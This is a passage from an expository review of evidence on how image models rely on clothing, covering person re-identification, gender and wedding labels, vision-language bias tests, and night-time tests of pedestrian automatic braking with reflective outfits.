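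### Removing or changing only the colour

*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) tests reliance on colour by converting Market-1501 images to greyscale. The rank-1 accuracy of PCB, a model trained on the colour images, fell from 93.2 per cent on the original test to 50.2 per cent when both the query and the gallery were grey, and to 13.6 per cent when only the query was grey. On DukeMTMC, another same-day dataset, the figures were 82.9, 34.2 and 9.1 per cent.

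Testing with every image in grey measures reliance on colour better than turning only the query grey. A grey query's vector may resemble those of people in grey or black clothes, which would mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. With every image in grey, PCB kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, whereas the ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested on object categories kept 92 per cent. Searching through thousands of pedestrians is harder than choosing among 16 categories, so the same loss of information lowers accuracy more. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if colour helps little in recognising a dog and a great deal in telling pedestrians apart.

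The same paper introduces Div-Market, a set of Market-1501 pictures in which an image generator changed the colour of the clothes but not their type. PCB ranked the right person first in 15.7 per cent of searches and among the first ten results in only 39.5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 93.2 per cent on the original images, because the new gallery contains 200 people with over a hundred pictures each on average, and the generator may have altered more than colour.

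The researchers also rendered computer models of 100 human bodies. They trained PCB on half of them, each in one outfit, and tested it on the other half, each in several outfits. It scored 25.5 per cent. Clothing was a correct guide to identity in every training image, and the model again failed to learn a rule that worked after a change of clothes. But the paper gives no score for the same bodies in unchanged clothes, so some of the difficulty may come from the rendered images themselves.

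### Which attributes help most

Psalta and colleagues asked which attributes contribute most to re-identification. They took a model based on CLIP's image encoder, kept its weights fixed, and added small trainable modules for attributes such as a red top, short sleeves or a backpack. For each image, in both training and testing, they switched on the modules that matched human annotators' labels. They trained versions with different sets of attributes and used a regression to estimate how much each attribute contributed.

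The main measure of accuracy was mean average precision, which is highest when all the images of the right person come at the top of the list. The original model scored 89.6 per cent on Market-1501. The score rose to 90.8 per cent with the true age group, gender and hair length, and to 94.6 per cent with the true clothing and accessories instead.

In the regression for Market-1501, lower-body clothing colour added about 2.0 percentage points, upper-body clothing colour 1.4 and age 1.2. On DukeMTMC, lower-body colour again added the most, but only 0.6 points, followed by gender with 0.5. Upper-body colour had no statistically significant effect there. No attribute had a significant effect on rank-1 accuracy on DukeMTMC, although the model was already right in at least nine out of ten searches and had little room to improve.

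These results show how much a model gains from being given the true attribute, not how much an ordinary model relies on it. If a model already detected the colour of every jacket perfectly, a colour label would add nothing, and the method would make jacket colour look unimportant. The weak effect of upper-body colour on DukeMTMC could therefore mean either that it is a poor cue or that the model was already using it well.

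In a dataset where nobody changes clothes, a correct colour label also helps identify a person because it is the same in every picture of them. Lower-body colour, upper-body colour and age, the three strongest attributes on Market-1501, are also the only three with more than two possible values. "Green trousers" therefore rules out more people than "no hat" does, regardless of which features the model relies on. This makes the greyscale test better evidence of reliance on colour, though Psalta and colleagues' results also show that the colour of trousers and skirts can be at least as informative as that of tops.

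### What body-identification networks retain

Models can identify people to some extent when clothing doesn't help. *Recognizing People by Body Shape Using Deep Networks of Images and Words* (Myers, Metz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pictures taken from close range, from up to 600 metres away and from a drone. In every correct match, the person wore different clothes in the two recordings. The researchers saw texture bias as an obstacle because new clothes change the colour and texture of the body unpredictably. They therefore combined a network trained only to identify people with one that had first learned to describe bodies in words such as "broad shoulders" and "pear-shaped".

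The combined model ranked the right person first in 36 per cent of searches and among the first ten in 88 per cent. The gallery had only 60 people, so a random order would have put the right person first in about 2 per cent of searches and among the first ten in about 17 per cent. At close range, the model ranked the right person first in 61 per cent of searches, but part of this success may have come from facial features.

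Metz and colleagues examined that possibility in four networks, including later versions of the two that Myers and colleagues had combined. They trained the networks on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people from nine datasets. About 59 per cent of the images came from datasets in which people changed clothes. The best network had a mean average precision of 70 per cent on PRCC, 43 per cent on DeepChange (surveillance images) and 23 per cent on HumanID (videos of people walking). Its training data included other images from PRCC and DeepChange but none from HumanID, which may explain some of the difference.

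When the researchers covered each detected face with a black box, all four networks became less accurate on PRCC and HumanID by most measures. The drop was smaller for the two more accurate networks. Earlier research had found that blurring faces barely affected re-identification, but five of its six datasets had no changes of clothing. Metz and colleagues suggest that constant clothing may have compensated for the blurred faces. If so, a same-day test can hide a model's dependence on faces as well as on clothes. The networks could also match cropped faces to some degree without being trained specifically to do so.

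Metz and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict other facts from the networks' vectors. It could predict a person's gender, whether the image showed the person from the front or the side, and which dataset the image came from. The more accurate networks retained more information about gender and viewpoint. The researchers did not test whether the vectors also contained information about clothing.

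In their last experiment, they found the directions in which the vectors of different people varied most and deleted them one after another. In the example of Anna and Ben, this would delete the number for jacket colour, and Anna in blue would then match Anna in red. With the real networks, deleting some of these directions improved rank-1 accuracy in all but one case. The relative improvement was nearly 90 per cent for some networks on DeepChange and at most 10 per cent on HumanID. A network's vectors can therefore contain useful information about identity that stronger but less useful variation obscures. Clothing is a plausible source of that variation, but so are viewpoint and image quality.

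Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, measured how much information three re-identification models retained about four attributes. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the attribute. In the last layer of every model, body mass index (calculated from weight and height) had the highest value, followed by camera elevation, gender, and the direction the person faced. Information about body mass index increased from the early to the late layers, while information about facing direction peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

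Pal and colleagues conclude that body mass index is the most important of the four attributes for recognition. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that the vectors contain information about build. Body mass index is a property of the person, so any model that separates individuals well will also separate their body mass indices, whatever cue it uses. Attributes with many values can also score higher on this scale. An attribute with two values, like gender here, cannot score above about 0.69, whereas body mass index reached 1.23 in one model. They acknowledge that such differences can affect comparisons between attributes. They did not measure clothing either, so neither study shows whether build or dress has more influence on a match.

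### Clothing in silhouettes

Early attempts to remove colour and fabric and give the model only a person's outline produced poor results. Qian and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on maps of body parts instead of photographs. It scored 19.9 per cent on the standard LTCC test and 7.5 per cent when people had changed clothes, compared with 20.1 per cent after a clothes change for the same network trained on photographs. They also compared Yang and colleagues' contour-sketch method with a plain ResNet-50 on BIWI, an older clothes-changing dataset. When people stood still, the contour method ranked the right person first in 21 per cent of searches and ResNet-50 did so in 41 per cent, though the two were almost equal at placing the right person in the top five.

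Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of black-and-white silhouettes. These show no colour or fabric, but clothing still changes the outline. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *BarbieGait* using computer-generated people. They filmed 521 volunteers with six cameras and made a virtual copy of each, matching bone lengths, twelve body circumferences and joint movements. They then dressed every copy in 100 random outfits. That many changes would have been impractical for real volunteers, who would also have walked slightly differently each time.

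Cai and colleagues defined the thickness of an outfit by how much it altered the silhouette:

thickness = area where the clothed and unclothed silhouettes differ / area of the unclothed silhouette

The outfits fall into ten levels based on the difference between the clothed and unclothed silhouettes, with each level covering 15 percentage points. In the highest level, this difference is larger than the unclothed silhouette. The gallery contained people in the thinnest clothing, and the queries showed them in the other nine levels.

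Cai and colleagues trained DeepGaitV2-P3D, a silhouette network, on other people from the same dataset. Its rank-1 accuracy was 85.4 per cent for the second-thinnest of the nine clothing levels, 47.9 per cent for the thickest, and 67.7 per cent on average. Part of the loss in accuracy came from the program that cut the silhouettes out of the pictures. With perfect silhouettes taken directly from the rendering software, the average was 91.2 per cent. Clothing therefore causes less difficulty when the outline is exact, but a system that works with camera images has to extract the outline first.

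Clothing can also affect networks that use only the estimated positions of joints. SkeletonGait, one of the best of these, fell from 91.4 to 56.1 per cent between the same two levels. Each virtual person's joints moved in the same way under every outfit, so thick clothes probably caused the drop by making the joints harder to locate in the image.

Results on real people vary between datasets. On SUSTech1K, which was recorded under controlled conditions, DeepGaitV2 identified 87.4 per cent of people under normal conditions and 53.4 per cent after a change of clothes. On CCPG, which has seven clothing conditions per person, it averaged 92.9 per cent. A silhouette can contain enough information to identify someone in new clothes, but this depends on the clothes and the quality of the silhouette.

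### People the detector missed

Confusing Anna with Ben is a different mistake from failing to detect either of them, and the way researchers build these datasets can hide detection failures. Qian and colleagues got their images by running a person detector on the videos, and Myers and colleagues discarded training images when their detector had low confidence. If an outfit had stopped the detector from finding someone, that person would have been missing from the images, and the re-identification scores would not have reflected the failure.

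## Labels that depend on how people dress

Many image models sort people into categories such as "groom", "woman" or "doctor". Most of the evidence that these labels depend on clothing comes from audits, in which researchers examine an existing dataset or test a trained model on pictures unlike its training images. More recent experiments keep the person the same and change the outfit.

### ImageNet's human classes

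A classifier can only output labels from its list, and the standard ImageNet list of 1,000 classes has no entry for "person". According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), no class on the list may be an ancestor of another in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts. "Person" is an ancestor of "groom", so the list could not include both.

*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts only three classes of people: baseball player, groom and scuba diver. All three usually wear distinctive outfits, and BagNet recognised grooms mainly by the transition from suit to neck. A pedestrian in jeans belongs to none of these classes, but the network must still divide its probability among the 1,000 labels. Its top label therefore has to be for something else in the picture, such as a garment, a bag or a parked car.

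Yang, Yau and colleagues marked the faces in 1,431,093 ImageNet images and found at least one face in 17 per cent of them. In the 49 clothing classes, which have 62,471 images, the share was 58.9 per cent. About 36,800 photographs therefore show a face but have a garment as the correct label. The three human classes have about 4,300 photographs between them if they are of average size. A network trained on ImageNet therefore gets far more examples of people labelled by their clothing than of people labelled as people.

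*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts ImageNet's classes into groups. One group contains ten kinds of robe, overgarment and cloak, and another contains four kinds of armour. A network that was not trained on a particular long or glittering garment could therefore give it any of many plausible wrong labels.

Blurring the faces in ImageNet seems to have little effect on how well detectors pretrained on it find people. Yang, Yau and colleagues pretrained one detector on the original images and another on images with blurred faces, then trained both on a dataset that, unlike ImageNet, has a "person" class. Average precision for people, a measure of detection accuracy, was 84.4 per cent with the original images and 84.8 per cent with the blurred ones. Bodies and clothes were visible in both versions, so the comparison cannot show which of them the detectors used.

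### Brides and grooms

In the best-known example of labels that depend on dress, image-recognition algorithms labelled a traditional American bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume" (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018, *Design AI so that it's fair*). Zou and Schiebinger write that the geographic make-up of the training data "partly explains" the difference. They note that the United States supplied more than 45 per cent of ImageNet's pictures, while China and India together supplied 3 per cent.

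These labels probably come from a demonstration by Google. A standard ImageNet classifier could not have produced them, because "bride" is not one of its 1,000 classes. *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (VentureBeat, 2018) describes a very similar pair of pictures, which Google researchers gave to Inception v3, a CNN trained on the Open Images collection. The network correctly labelled a white bride in a Western dress. For a bride of Asian descent in traditional dress, its labels included "clothing", "event" and "performance art", and it did not recognise that the picture showed a person. *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Tulsee Doshi, 2018) makes the same point with four wedding photographs from different traditions.

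Besides dress, the two brides differed in skin colour and may have differed in jewellery, pose and surroundings, any of which could have changed the labels. Two photographs are also too few to estimate an error rate.

Zou and Schiebinger cite *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) for the bride example. That paper also reports a larger test with grooms. The researchers first estimated where the training photographs came from. In Open Images, they could identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures. About 32 per cent of these came from the United States and 60 per cent from six countries in North America and Europe, while China supplied 1 per cent and India 2 per cent. ImageNet was similarly uneven, with about 45 per cent from the United States. The ImageNet estimate covers the full collection of 14 million images rather than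 the 1.2 million used to train the tested network, and neither estimate counts wedding photographs separately.

They then asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community the workers identified with. Two versions of Inception v3, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, gave "groom" much lower probabilities for the workers' pictures of grooms than for those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet version often labeled the workers' pictures "chain mail", and its other labels included "academic gown" and "vestment".

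Shankar and colleagues also collected groom photographs from the web by country. The Open Images version gave consistently high probabilities to grooms from the United States and Australia, but its probabilities for grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. The researchers had found these photographs with another image classifier, which may have missed the grooms that were hardest to recognise. If so, the true difference between countries would be larger.

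The wrong labels were mostly names of attire, which suggests that the network was responding to the clothes. But when Shankar and colleagues mapped the pixels to which the network's answer was most sensitive, the maps highlighted the face in every case they examined, which they called surprising. One possible reason is that faces often appear in ImageNet's clothing classes, so a face could count as evidence for a garment. The maps cannot rule out an influence from the clothes, because they show where the network is sensitive but not what it detects there.

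These results are for models from 2017 and 2018. In an early retest, Google ran the original two bride pictures through models from the top five teams in a competition on photographs from under-represented regions. VentureBeat reports that four of the five models did not predict "bride", although they recognised a person. There appears to be no published repeat of either wedding test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the old errors are poor evidence of what current systems would predict.

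### What predicts a gender label

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how much different parts of a photograph reveal about the gender label of the person in it. They define a gender artifact as a visual cue correlated with gender that a modern classifier can learn and people can interpret. They removed parts of the images, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish "female" from "male" on what remained, and tested it on new images altered in the same way. To test body joints and average colours, they used simpler classifiers or numerical inputs.

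Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen picture labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture labelled "male". Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4% |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7% |
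| Background, with the person's exact outline masked | 79.6% |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| White rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% |

The classifier did almost as well without the background as with it. It still scored 70.8 per cent when a rectangle hid the whole person, so the background also contained a good deal of information. Even three numbers for average colour beat guessing. Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour helps because many people labelled "male" stand on grassy sports fields, while many labelled "female" appear in close-ups.

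Classifiers also learned mostly from colour when the images were very small. When Meister and colleagues reduced the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was 61.9 per cent in colour but close to guessing in grey, at 51.9 per cent. A simple classifier given only a list of which of 80 kinds of object each image contained reached an AUC of 75.4 per cent. Ties were among the strongest signs of "male" and handbags among the strongest signs of "female".

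None of these tests isolates clothing. The difference of about 18 percentage points between the visible person and the white silhouette comes from everything inside the outline, including the face, hair and skin. The silhouette can also show some clothing, such as a skirt or a wide coat. To measure how much clothing matters, the researchers would have needed pictures with the clothes masked and the face visible, and the reverse.

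Because a separate classifier was trained on each kind of altered image, the scores measure what information is available in that kind of image. Learning which parts the whole-image classifier relies on would require altering only the test images, as Burgert and colleagues did.

The labels may also reflect the cue being tested. Meister and colleagues took gender labels for COCO from human-written captions, and for Open Images they used annotators' perceptions of gender. Someone describing a distant figure probably judges by hair and dress, so a classifier that does the same may be reproducing the labels accurately. Meister and colleagues go further and conclude that this kind of gender prediction is nearly incoherent. The output could amount to a prediction about who is most likely to hold an umbrella or be running.

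These cues appear in more than one collection. A classifier trained on whole COCO images scored 91.2 per cent on Open Images, and one trained on Open Images scored 76.4 per cent on COCO. Both scores are well above guessing.

### The same person in different clothes

Researchers can now use image generators to change an outfit while keeping the person largely the same. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces for *StylisticBias* and used an image-editing model to make about 50 variations of each, each with one change, such as glasses, a beard or different clothes. They tested six openly available models that accept pictures and text, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

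For each picture, the models answered 25 questions that forced a choice between two descriptions, such as "wealthy" or "poor". The researchers asked every question 12 times, varying the order of the options and the random seed. They measured the effect of an edit as

shift = share of favourable answers after the edit − share before the edit

Changing clothing had larger effects than the other kinds of edit. For people generated as thin, business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 9.4 percentage points on average, and worn or distressed clothes lowered it by 18.2. For people generated as obese, business clothes raised it by 16.7 points, and worn or distressed clothes lowered it by 13.7.

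The clothing images also differ from the originals in framing. The originals show only the head and shoulders, while the clothing images show the whole body, a difference Kolli and colleagues warn readers about. Comparing two outfits largely avoids this problem because both images use the same framing. The difference between business and worn clothes was 27.6 points for thin people and 30.4 for obese people, so dress evidently had a large effect of its own.

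The framing also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that age amplifies the effect of clothing. Kolli and colleagues base this conclusion on their finding that every style of clothing produced a more favourable shift for elderly people than for young ones. The table shows four of the eight styles they compared.

| Style | Shift for young people | Shift for elderly people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
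| Smart casual | +8.2 points | +17.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Business | +8.5 points | +16.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Sporty | +2.1 points | +8.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Streetwear | −6.7 points | +1.7 points | 8.4 points |

The difference between elderly and young people is similar for every style. The gap between smart casual and streetwear is 15.6 points for elderly people and 14.9 for young people, which suggests that age does not amplify the effect of clothing. A simpler explanation for the age difference is that the face is smaller in a full-body picture, so signs of age are harder to see.

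Across all kinds of edit, judgements of style and wealth shifted most, while judgements of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly changed. Clothing affected Gemma 4's judgements less than Gemma 3's. The models are small by current standards and could not decline to judge, so the results may not carry over to larger systems that can answer freely.

Kolli and colleagues did not ask about occupation, gender or role. Experiments that change only the outfit and record such labels seem to be rare, although several recent papers use parts of this design. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) asks a model for a label and a reason, then edits the feature the model cited. In one example, a model identifies a man as a doctor, citing his white coat and stethoscope, and the edit replaces the stethoscope with red headphones. If the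 model still answers "doctor", the coat may have been enough, so a full test would also remove the coat alone and then both items. Another example changes both a firefighter's gender and the fire hose, so either change could explain a different answer.

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) examines which image edits make a model more likely to favour a job candidate. These include replacing casual clothes with business suits, adding office backgrounds or smiles, and cropping more closely. When an image has all of these changes, it is impossible to tell from that image how much the suit contributed.

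*GeoBiaset* (2026), a benchmark of bias in guessing where a picture was taken, has a related problem because it dresses its generated people from a separate list of garments for each race and gender. A suit and tie is on the lists for both white and Black men, but most garments are on only one of those two lists. Comparing the effects of race and dress would require showing people of every group in the same clothes.

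*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reverses the outfit swap. Its editing instructions change a person's face to suggest one of ten combinations of race and gender, and keep the clothing, body, pose and background fixed. Since a female face on a man's clothed body might confuse a model, the researchers also analysed only the images in which the new face matched the person's original gender presentation. The models' multiple-choice answers still differed by gender, so clothing is not the only influence on such judgements, even if it is a strong one.

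### Labels for which clothing is the right cue

A label based on clothing can be correct. Firefighters have no characteristic body shape, and their uniform and equipment may be the only evidence of their job in a photograph. *STRIVE* (2026), which tests how models judge the plausibility of scenes, counts a profession as identifiable if a viewer could guess it from a picture of the person in typical work clothes against a white background. A uniform, special equipment or another highly distinctive appearance is enough.

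Some systems instruct a model to consider how people dress. *DSO* (2025) includes prompts for an assistant that helps blind users find the person in a picture who most likely has a certain job. The prompts tell the model to judge by clothing, tools and setting, and to avoid stereotypes. To pick out the chef from two people in a kitchen, the model can reasonably use a chef's jacket but not gender. The jacket can still mislead, for example at a costume party.

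*HumaniBench* (2025) has similar instructions for occupation, but also tells models to consider clothing, hair, accessories and posture when they infer gender. The models should note ambiguity and answer "Uncertain" when their confidence is below 0.4. Inferring gender from clothes is harder to justify than inferring a job from a uniform, because dress conventions vary between places and many people ignore them. A model that labels a man in a robe "female" may be following such instructions correctly.

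"Person" is different from all of these, because a model that misses a bride has made an error whatever she is wearing.

### Missing attire or reliance on clothing

The wedding errors have two common explanations. The training data may have contained too few examples of the attire, or the model may have relied more on clothing than on human shape. Both can be true, and missing examples of attire do the most harm to a model that relies on clothing.

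The first explanation alone can account for Shankar and colleagues' results for "groom". Grooms have no special body shape, so even a model that represents human anatomy accurately would have to learn what they wear in Hyderabad. The results for "woman" are more informative because dress should matter less for that label, yet the Open Images network also gave it lower probabilities on the Hyderabad pictures. But these pictures probably also differed from the standard test set in setting and photographic style, so the cause remains uncertain.

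A better test would use the label "person" and control both the training data and the outfit. Researchers could choose a close-fitting garment with an unfamiliar pattern and leave it out of the training set. They could then photograph the same people in that garment and in ordinary clothes, with the same pose and background, and also photograph the ordinary clothes on a hanger. The table shows what two idealised networks would do.

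| Test image | Network that uses only body shape | Network that uses only clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Person in ordinary clothes | "Person" | "Person" |
| Person in the unfamiliar garment | "Person" | Misses the person |
| Ordinary clothes on a hanger | No person | "Person" |
| Person in the unfamiliar garment, after training on it | "Person" | "Person" |

The second and third rows distinguish the networks. The last row does not, because adding photographs of the missing garment would correct the second network's error, but the network would still rely on clothing and fail again on the next unfamiliar outfit. A model can therefore improve after photographs from more countries are added without having learned to use human shape.

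Real networks would fall somewhere between these extremes. Either network could succeed by recognizing faces or hands, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with those parts covered. The garment must be close-fitting so that it does not hide the outline as well.

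## Tests with real clothing and failures reported in use

Road-safety researchers have run experiments close to the one described above, in which the body, pose and background stay the same and only the outfit changes. They send a dummy across a road in different clothes and record whether an approaching car brakes. These tests include headlights, darkness and real fabric, which experiments on altered photographs leave out. But the researchers can usually observe only the car's behaviour, not which images the carmaker used for training or whether the car's person detector found the dummy in a given run. Failures in everyday use are even harder to interpret, because an unusual outfit tends to come with an unusual posture, object or setting.

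### Reflective strips and automatic braking

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect a person in the way and the driver does not react. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that rates cars, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that such systems reduce pedestrian crash rates by 27 per cent overall but make almost no difference on dark roads.

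Two of its researchers examined whether brighter clothing or better street lighting would help. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each car had at least one forward-facing camera, and two of the three also had radar. The cars approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

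- a black sweatshirt and black trousers
- the same black clothes with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- black clothes with a highly reflective running jacket
- a white sweatshirt and white trousers

The strips and the jacket were retroreflective, so they sent light from a car's headlights back towards the car and looked very bright to the driver. Strips on the joints help human drivers in particular, because people quickly recognise a walking figure from the movement of a few bright points. Road workers wear a similar pattern, though usually on orange or yellow cloth.

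The researchers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level that the US government recommends. They tested every combination of outfit and lighting with low-beam headlights, and added a high-beam test with black clothing on the unlit road. For each run they calculated

speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began

A car that stops in time scores 100 per cent, and any lower score means a collision. The collision counts in the first table are derived from the percentages that Kidd and Spivey report.

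| Car | Runs | Collisions | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 46 (84%) | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 52 (88%) | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 1 (2%) | 98% |

The second table gives the average speed reduction for each outfit with low beams, as published by IIHS.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
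| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams on the unlit road, the reductions for the dummy in black were 40 per cent for the Honda, 68 per cent for the Mazda and 100 per cent for the Subaru.

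Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with a few narrow reflective strips added to the plain black outfit, including those at 20 lux. In the same light without the strips, the Mazda lost 84 per cent of its speed and the Honda 39 per cent.

The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips. IIHS writes that the car slowed by more than 80 per cent even in that run, but this figure appears to be the average of all runs in that condition. Kidd and Spivey report an average speed reduction of 98 per cent over all 53 of the Subaru's runs. The car stopped completely in 52 of them, so if the published averages are right, the Subaru, which had the best of the three systems, lost at most about a fifth of its speed in the run that ended in a collision.

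Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers ran at most three trials per combination from each side, and ended a series early when a car had clearly stopped responding or had nearly halted twice in a row. Each percentage in the second table is therefore based on about four runs, so a single missed response could lower it by 25 points. The Honda, for example, may not really have done worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. Kidd and Spivey used no statistical tests, partly because they had so few cars. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they appear for two cars at all three lighting levels.

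### Darkness, glare or an unfamiliar appearance

Darkness explains some of the failures. On the unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, including plain black, so those runs provide no evidence about the effect of clothing. But the Mazda responded to black clothes and not to the same clothes with bright strips, a difference that darkness cannot explain.

Glare is a more plausible explanation. A very bright patch can saturate part of a camera image, or cause the camera to shorten its exposure and leave everything else too dark. The Honda's results fit this well, because the car did not slow for either retroreflective outfit at any lighting level but slowed for white clothing once the crosswalk was lit. The Mazda's results fit less well, because it slowed by more than half for the jacket, which should reflect more light than a few strips.

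Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips on black cloth as a "segmented form" instead of a complete human one. The strips leave the body's outline unchanged but break its surface into bright pieces with strong edges. A detector that relied only on global shape would ignore those edges, provided the camera recorded the outline. A detector that depends on contours or patterns inside the outline would be likely to fail as the Mazda's did. The failure is not specific evidence of the texture bias measured with cue-conflict images, because the strips add contours as well as a pattern.

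In the standard IIHS test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and international specifications fix many of its other properties so that sensors will register it as a person. Kidd and Spivey warn that this could encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly around the dummy. However, an unfamiliar outfit does not always defeat such a system. The Honda performed best when the dummy wore white, which also differs from the standard outfit.

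The type of sensor alone does not determine how well a system detects pedestrians, either. Two of the three cars had radar, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips must have had it. Radar depends little on how bright a garment looks, so that car's system could probably have registered an object in the road even if its camera failed. It may have required the camera to confirm a person before braking. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes another night test with eight small SUVs, whose systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. Some worked much better than others, but no one type of technology was best.

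Kidd and Spivey could not examine how the systems work internally because they are proprietary. A car that fails to brake may have recorded a poor image, recorded a good one but not detected a person, or detected a person and not acted on it. The researchers conclude only that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too "brittle" to cope with variations in appearance. Access to the camera images and the detector's output for each frame would help narrow down the cause. It would also help to test a well-lit dummy wearing strips of ordinary white tape, which would preserve the broken-up pattern without the glare, and a dummy wearing a single reflective patch with the same total area as the strips, which would preserve much of the glare without the pattern.

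The carmakers have not offered an explanation either. In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda promised to analyse the findings closely and called the tests "non-standard". Kidd told the site that pedestrians should keep wearing reflective strips, because human drivers see them well and can react.

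### High-visibility workwear

The IIHS dummy wore its strips on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent fabric. Kidd and Spivey thought that the brighter background might preserve the human form, but left the question to later research. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), tests four newer cars with a dummy in standard non-reflective clothing and with the same dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which meet the American standard for high-visibility workwear.

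A driver again held a steady 40 km/h until the car gave a collision warning, then released the accelerator but did not brake. The dummy crossed at walking pace, and the night runs used low beams with no street lighting. The table shows in how many of the five runs each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
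|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Together, the four cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs with standard clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing, but individual cars changed in opposite directions. The Malibu did better with high-visibility clothing. The Accord failed in every high-visibility run without warning or braking, though it had given a warning in three of five night runs with standard clothing.

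The Accord's result could be due to chance, because there were so few runs. If the clothing made no difference and the car responded in three of ten runs, there would be a one-in-twelve chance that all three were among the five with standard clothing. The IIHS results make this explanation less likely, because another Honda model also did not slow in any run with retroreflective clothing. AAA had confirmed with Honda that the Accord had the company's latest system.

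The Accord's daytime results help to separate the possible causes. By day, the car avoided the dummy in the same workwear in all five runs and began to brake at almost the same distance as for standard clothing, so the fluorescent colour and the cut of the garments were not a problem in themselves. The obvious difference at night is that the retroreflective material shines in the headlights. This favours glare as the cause, but it does not exclude learned appearance, because the same garment looks different to the camera after dark and the detector may have been trained on workwear only in daylight.

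Whether a car avoids the dummy is also an imperfect measure of whether it detected it. The Tesla warned the driver in all 20 of its runs, so its four collisions came from braking too late, too little or not at all. By day, with standard clothing, it never applied emergency braking. In three of those runs it missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres, only because releasing the accelerator slows an electric car. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. Counting only collisions would make these daytime results look like a failure to recognise a person in ordinary clothes.

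AAA had tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, when none of them avoided the dummy in any night run. In the newer test, the Camry avoided it in every run, whatever the dummy wore. The Camry's results, like the Subaru's, show that a production car can avoid a dummy wearing these garments. Clothing effects measured in one generation of cars may therefore not last into the next.

### Detecting people by the material they wear

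Ono (2025), in *HitoMi-Cam*, describes a detector he built to find clothes and ignore shape. He reasoned that ordinary detectors may miss a casualty who lies twisted or half buried after a disaster, because they have learned from pictures of people in typical postures (about 85 per cent of the people in the COCO collection are upright).

Cotton, polyester and wool reflect light in characteristic ways, especially in the near-infrared, just beyond visible red. HitoMi-Cam photographs a scene through four filters, centred on wavelengths of 457, 565, 645 and 735 nanometres, so each pixel has four numbers. A very small neural network uses these numbers to score each pixel for various types of clothing and background, then labels it "clothing" or "not clothing" without using neighbouring pixels. The program then removes isolated clothing pixels, joins the rest into regions and draws a box around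 each region.

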